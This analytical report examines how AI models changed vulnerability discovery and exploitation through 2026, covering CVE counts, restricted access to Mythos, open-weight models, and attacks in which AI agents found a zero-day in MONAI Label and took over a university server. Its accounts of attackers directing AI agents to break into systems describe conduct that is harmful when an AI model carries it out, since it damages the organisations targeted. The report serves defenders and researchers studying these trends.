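The main objection to restricting access is that defenders outside the chosen group have to wait for others to protect them. Europe got access to Mythos only after a standoff, according to TNW. Restrictions can also block legitimate work, as when safeguards stopped Yang and colleagues from testing Astra on isolated copies of software. The August arrangement is of limited use to owners of old equipment because the scanning service is for business customers who want to check their own code, and a hospital, for example, rarely has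 the source code for its medical scanner.

For software that nobody will patch, a head start is useful only if owners use it to isolate or replace their systems. A hospital that isolates or replaces ten of its 400 old devices a month would protect 60 of them during a six-month head start, while a hospital that doesn't know it has a problem would protect none. Schneier expects monitoring by AI companies to become increasingly irrelevant as more people run powerful models on their own computers, so the length of the head start depends partly on how soon openly available models catch up.

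AI companies could help these owners by telling them which devices have serious flaws that nobody will fix. Attackers could also use a public list to find targets, so the companies would have to warn owners privately, but many makers of old devices no longer know who owns them.

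## How quickly the change has appeared

In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory-safety error in SQLite, a database program that runs on nearly every smartphone. In September 2026 an attacker's AI agents found a zero-day in a university's medical-imaging server and took over the server. A model can succeed in a test long before defenders use it widely, and the number of published vulnerabilities, the attackers' methods and the victims' losses can each change at a different time. People arguing about how fast AI is changing security often treat such events as evidence of a single change.

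| Event | When | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model succeeds in a test | November 2024 for finding a flaw in widely used software, January 2026 for writing dozens of exploits | Big Sleep, Heelan's QuickJS experiment |
| Defenders use it widely | April 2026 | Project Glasswing |
| More vulnerabilities become public | From January 2026, and faster from June | CVE totals |
| Attackers use it | 2025 for break-ins, May 2026 for a zero-day exploit | Reports by Anthropic and Google |
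| Losses rise | No clear sign by early December 2026 | None yet |

### From one flaw to thousands

In 2024 and 2025, automatic searches mostly depended on systems that experts had built for the purpose. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which teams combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. In the semifinal in August 2024, their systems found 37 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted. In the final a year later, they found 86 percent, along with 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The two rounds used different programs, so the increase is only a rough measure of progress.

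By February 2026 a general-purpose model needed much less help. That month Anthropic credited Claude Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, though the model could rarely exploit them. In April Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser. They hadn't trained it specifically for this, and they attribute the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work. Making a model better at programming may therefore also make it better at hacking, even if its developer doesn't intend that.

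Publicly available models followed within months. In the ExploitBench results from May, only one of them had run its own code through Chrome's JavaScript engine, and only on one bug. By October the security company XBOW had used a public OpenAI model to chain three Chrome flaws into an exploit that ran code on Windows. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) values the chain at $250,000 and says the work took six days. XBOW's staff are specialists, so the result doesn't show what an amateur could do with the same model.

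### How far behind open-weight models are

A company can withhold a model or filter the requests people send it, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download and run the model. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, in October and published its weights on 4 November.

According to TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, which is still 48 points above the previous Kimi model's 33 percent. People who download the weights can train the model further and may restore some of the lost ability.

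If Kimi K3.1 Pro can do what Mythos Preview did in April, open-weight models took about seven months to catch up. If it can't, they are already eight months behind. The hacking test can't show which is true, because models with similar scores can perform very differently on real targets.

Attackers already use open-weight models, even though these still lag behind the leading ones. Unit 42 identified a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek as an agent that looked for targets, collected exploit tools and started attacks by itself. However, the confirmed damage came from flaws the attacker exploited by hand.

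### Why the catalogue doubled

CVE.ICU, a site that counts CVE entries, lists 48,150 for 2025 and had counted 97,664 for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by the previous afternoon. FIRST, an international association of security teams, had forecast 66,000 for 2026. The total passed that forecast in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*.

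Growth has sped up during the year. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. If the total passed 66,000 on September 1, it has since grown by about 13,000 a month, and a later date would mean faster growth.

Mythos Preview can't have started the rise, because January's disclosures were already about a quarter above the monthly average for 2025. It may have contributed later. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) puts June's disclosures 43 percent above the average of the previous six months, and in July they exceeded 10,000. Finders usually give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so flaws reported in April would often have become public by July. This timing is consistent with Mythos Preview contributing, but many other people were searching with other models.

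Two statements from November seem to give opposite pictures of AI's part in this. On 2 November Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quoted a social-media comment that 3 percent of all critical bugs in history had come to light within a month. A week later VulnCheck attributed only 442 of the year's 93,450 CVE entries to Anthropic, and knew of attackers using two of them. (VulnCheck's total four days later was nearly 6,800 higher, so the 93,450 probably left out the most recent entries.)

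Both statements can be true. According to the comment, this year's roughly 100,000 bugs would increase the all-time total by 26 percent, which implies an earlier total of about 385,000. At 13,000 a month, the whole catalogue grows by about 3 percent a month. The figure for critical bugs is about what this general growth would produce, so it isn't evidence that AI is especially good at finding them. The comment gives no method, and it assumes that each flaw was found in the month it became public.

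VulnCheck counted only the flaws it could trace to Anthropic, so its total of 442 may miss those that Glasswing's partners found with Mythos Preview and published under their own names. The total also leaves out most of the findings that still await a fix, because an entry usually appears with the patch. But Anthropic's own searches explain very little of the surge, since even ten times that total would be less than a tenth of the increase over 2025, which is almost 50,000 entries.

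Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI searches account for "a majority of what we're seeing". That is an expert's judgement, and the direct evidence for it is limited. In July Garrity combined two lists and counted 1,061 flaws credited to AI, equal to about 3 percent of the entries published in the first half of the year. People who report flaws don't have to say which tools they used, so the true share is certainly higher, but nobody knows by how much.

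### How counting rules change the totals

Some of the growth may come from changes in who reports flaws. Hundreds of organisations can assign CVE numbers, and when a new one starts, previously unlisted flaws enter the catalogue. Garrity links a jump in exploited flaws from 2024 to three companies, Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, which had begun assigning numbers to WordPress plugin flaws on a large scale. The count could have risen this way even if plugins had not become less safe. VulnCheck also assigns numbers, and it published 34 of the 495 flaws it counted as newly exploited in the first half of 2026.

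The size of the measured increase depends on each company's counting rules. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 21,667 disclosures for the first half of 2026, up 8 percent on the previous period. VulnCheck's figures imply about 35,000 CVE entries in the same six months, up 45 percent. Someone who used only Flashpoint's figure might conclude that little had changed by June.

The catalogue also misses flaws, especially in old versions. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), an article by the security company Chainguard, describes "silent fixes", flaws that developers repaired in the current version, sometimes years ago, without ever requesting a CVE number. A scanner that relies on the catalogue can't detect these flaws, so a company may keep running the old version. Chainguard's Athena project has collected more than 40,000 findings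 since June, and a large share affect only old versions. It chose 50 silent fixes for its first batch of disclosures. Chainguard sells maintained versions of open-source software, so it benefits when customers worry about old ones. Its account is still plausible, because AI searches of the software companies run will mostly cover old code.

If someone now requests CVE numbers for old flaws that have already been fixed, the 2026 total will rise. A yearly CVE total therefore counts the flaws recorded that year. It is a good guide to how many warnings administrators must read, but a poor guide to how many flaws developers created or how much danger users face.

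### Attacks in which AI found or built the exploit

Attackers had used Claude Code to break into organisations in 2025, but the first zero-day exploit linked to AI became public on 11 May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. It let an attacker with a valid password bypass the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The exploit used a logic flaw, an exception in the code that contradicted the login rule. Google warned the tool's makers and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

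Google is highly confident that AI was used to develop the exploit, though it doesn't think its own model, Gemini, was involved. It inferred this from the program's unusually thorough explanatory notes, neat textbook layout and a severity score that the model had made up. According to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, earlier exploits of this kind probably went unnoticed.

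A stronger case became public in November. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, describes a server that Amazon's investigators found in September. The server ran Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents for security tests, and the investigators could see the attacker's prompts and everything the agents had done. The attacker had given the agents the addresses of machines at universities in East Asia and told them to break in, but had not chosen each step.

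Most of what the agents tried failed. In one attempt they took 148 actions over 16 hours and achieved nothing. In another they spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. They succeeded only when they came across MONAI Label, a program researchers use to label medical scans. It had a previously unknown flaw that let a stranger save files where they didn't belong.

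The agents took about 11 minutes to start writing files to the server and gained full control of it in a later session, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). Amazon suspects the attacker broke into a second university in the same way but hasn't confirmed it.

MONAI Label resembles the neglected software that Ptacek had in mind. It requires no login by default, and its newest release dates from 2024. The maintainers corrected the code on 19 October, but a month later they still hadn't released the corrected version. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that CISA had by then listed the flaw as one that attackers use.

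Other reports from the autumn suggest attackers were adopting agents more generally. Google saw Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies, and Gambit Security, another security firm, documented criminals using it against online shops. Attackers used a similar tool, Artex, against South Korean financial institutions. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports a case in which no person took part in turning the patches into exploits. These reports are better evidence that attackers now use agents than that AI-found zero-days have become common.

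### Exploitation before and after April

If AI had made attackers much more productive, the number of flaws they exploit should have risen sharply. Several companies track this number. The table's earlier figure comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation*, which covers the first half of 2025.

| Who counted | Exploited flaws in 2026 | Earlier figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 495, January to June | 432, January to June 2025 | up 15 percent |
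| Recorded Future | 215, January to June | 161, January to June 2025 | up 34 percent |
| Google | 141, January to August | 127, all of 2025 | up 67 percent per month |

The totals differ because each organization decides what counts as evidence of exploitation. Flashpoint lists 239 exploited flaws for the first half of the year, while CISA lists 82. The three counts that can be compared with an earlier figure all rose, but the largest of them rose least. Compared with the previous six months, VulnCheck's count grew by 10 percent while the number of CVE entries grew by 45 percent.

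The half-year figures combine three months before Mythos Preview with three months after it. Recorded Future also reports that the monthly number rose by an average of seven a month between January and June. If the rise was steady, the number went from about 18 in January to about 53 in June. That would be a large increase, but it began before Anthropic announced the model.

The growth has come from known flaws rather than zero-days. In 2025 attackers had exploited 29 percent of VulnCheck's listed flaws by the day of publication, up from 24 percent in 2024, according to Garrity. In the first half of 2026 the share fell to 23 percent, and the number of such flaws fell to 116, from about 128 per half-year in 2025. Google also attributes the increase in exploitation to known flaws. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and published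 warnings than to search for new flaws.

Attackers don't seem to prefer the flaws that AI finds. They had used 14 of Garrity's 1,061 AI-credited flaws, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the rate for flaws in general. The 14 include flaws in Windows, Linux and the publishing program Ghost. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. At the 1.3 percent rate, they would have used about six, but such small numbers vary a lot by chance, and attackers have had only months to use the newest entries.

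There is even less evidence about losses. Recorded Future found that ransomware groups in the first half of 2026 kept using established methods, such as tricking people into running commands, attacking systems open to the internet and misusing ordinary administration tools. It concluded that AI mostly added to what attackers already did. But its report doesn't compare ransom payments before and after April. The FBI doesn't publish each year's total of reported cybercrime losses until the following spring, so a rise in losses in the second half of 2026 might not be visible yet.

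### What nobody would notice

Amazon learned of the MONAI Label attack because the attacker had left the control panel on the internet without a password. Google identified AI's work in the May exploit from features that a careful criminal could easily have deleted. Both discoveries depended on carelessness, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. Nobody has a basis for estimating what share of attacks using an AI-found zero-day investigators recognise. Two known cases would mean about four attacks in total if they recognise one in two, 40 if they recognise one in twenty, and 2,000 if they recognise one in a thousand.

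Intelligence agencies have the strongest reason to stay hidden and the largest budgets, and they may hold exploits for years before using them. Their victims may never learn how the intruders got in. Attacks on programs that companies write for themselves are also missing from these counts, because such programs rarely get CVE entries. Attacks on old routers and cameras often go unnoticed too.

Counts of exploited flaws also don't measure the number of victims. A flaw used against ten servers counts the same as one used against 10,000. If AI mainly helped criminals attack more victims with flaws they already knew, losses could rise while the counts stayed level. Old flaws remain useful to attackers, since 53 of the 215 on Recorded Future's list had become public before 2025.

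Evidence of attacks also arrives late. The flaws in Recorded Future's list had been public for an average of 564 days when someone first reported or detected an attack, although the median was only 31 days. Garrity warns that it is too early to know whether exploitation will grow as fast as the catalogue. The flat zero-day figures are good evidence against a sudden wave of attacks before July, but weak evidence about the months since then, when the public gained access to much stronger models.

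### How the forecasts have fared

Heelan's January 2026 forecast has partly come true. He thought that finding flaws and writing exploits already depended mainly on how many tokens an organisation could use. His own experiment supported this for a small program, but it wasn't yet true of browsers. XBOW's Chrome exploit suggests that by October specialists could produce browser exploits with a public model.

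Heelan's larger prediction was that states and criminal groups would soon be limited more by tokens than by the number of hackers they employ. He gave no date, and the evidence is still mixed. The attacker Amazon reported gave the agents a goal and a list of addresses and let them choose the methods, as Heelan had described. The attacker Unit 42 reported still did the successful part by hand. Heelan's doubts about agents in live networks look reasonable, given how many of the Cairn agents' attempts failed.

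heise's *AI and Security* went further than Heelan did, concluding from his experiment that someone could now afford to build an arsenal of zero-day exploits for almost all internet-connected devices. Nobody has publicly shown such an arsenal, and a state that owned one would keep it secret.

On 30 March Ptacek predicted that within months much, perhaps most, high-impact vulnerability research would consist of pointing an agent at source code. Eight months later, he seems largely right about how people search for vulnerabilities. Published flaws have doubled, Bressers attributes most of the recent ones to AI, and maintainers such as curl's are receiving the steady supply of accurate reports he worried about. It is harder to judge whether most high-impact research now works this way, because nobody counts it separately.

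Garrity concluded in July that AI-assisted discovery had been overhyped and that its effect so far was "real but modest". This conflicts less with Ptacek's forecast than it seems to, because Garrity measured attacks, while Ptacek predicted a change in research, which can come before a change in attacks. Ptacek also expected attackers to go after neglected targets everywhere. There is one clear example of this, MONAI Label, but no confirmed wave of such attacks.

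FIRST's forecast was the least accurate. By 13 November, with seven weeks of the year left, VulnCheck's count was 52 percent above it. The forecast was based on earlier growth, so it could hardly have accounted for a new way of searching for vulnerabilities.

### How long fuzzing took to spread

In the longer term, Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, after a transition that "may be tumultuous" and might favour attackers at first. It is too early to check this forecast. They cite fuzzing as a precedent. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they later became one of the defenders' standard tools.

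Barton Miller's students at the University of Wisconsin first crashed Unix programs with random input, a method called fuzzing, in 1988. AFL, a fuzzer that made the method much easier to use, appeared in 2013, and Google started its free OSS-Fuzz service in 2016, 28 years after the first experiment. AI agents went from Big Sleep's discovery in SQLite to Anthropic's free OSS Scanner in 23 months. The difference is smaller if fuzzing's progress is measured from AFL, which appeared only three years before OSS-Fuzz.

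Fuzzing a library usually requires someone to write a small program that feeds it inputs, and different libraries need different programs. An agent can read the documentation and do this work itself, which helps to explain agents' speed. An agent can also turn a crash into an exploit, a slow job that fuzzers left to experts. That delay gave some protection to defenders who adopted fuzzing late, but those who adopt AI late will have less.

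Fuzzing also spread unevenly. Google's service concentrated on important projects whose maintainers could deal with the results. About a decade after AFL appeared, Nikolić and Jain searched a broad range of Ubuntu programs and still found bugs in hundreds of them. The tools had been free for years, but many of these programs had nobody with time to run the tools or fix the bugs they found.
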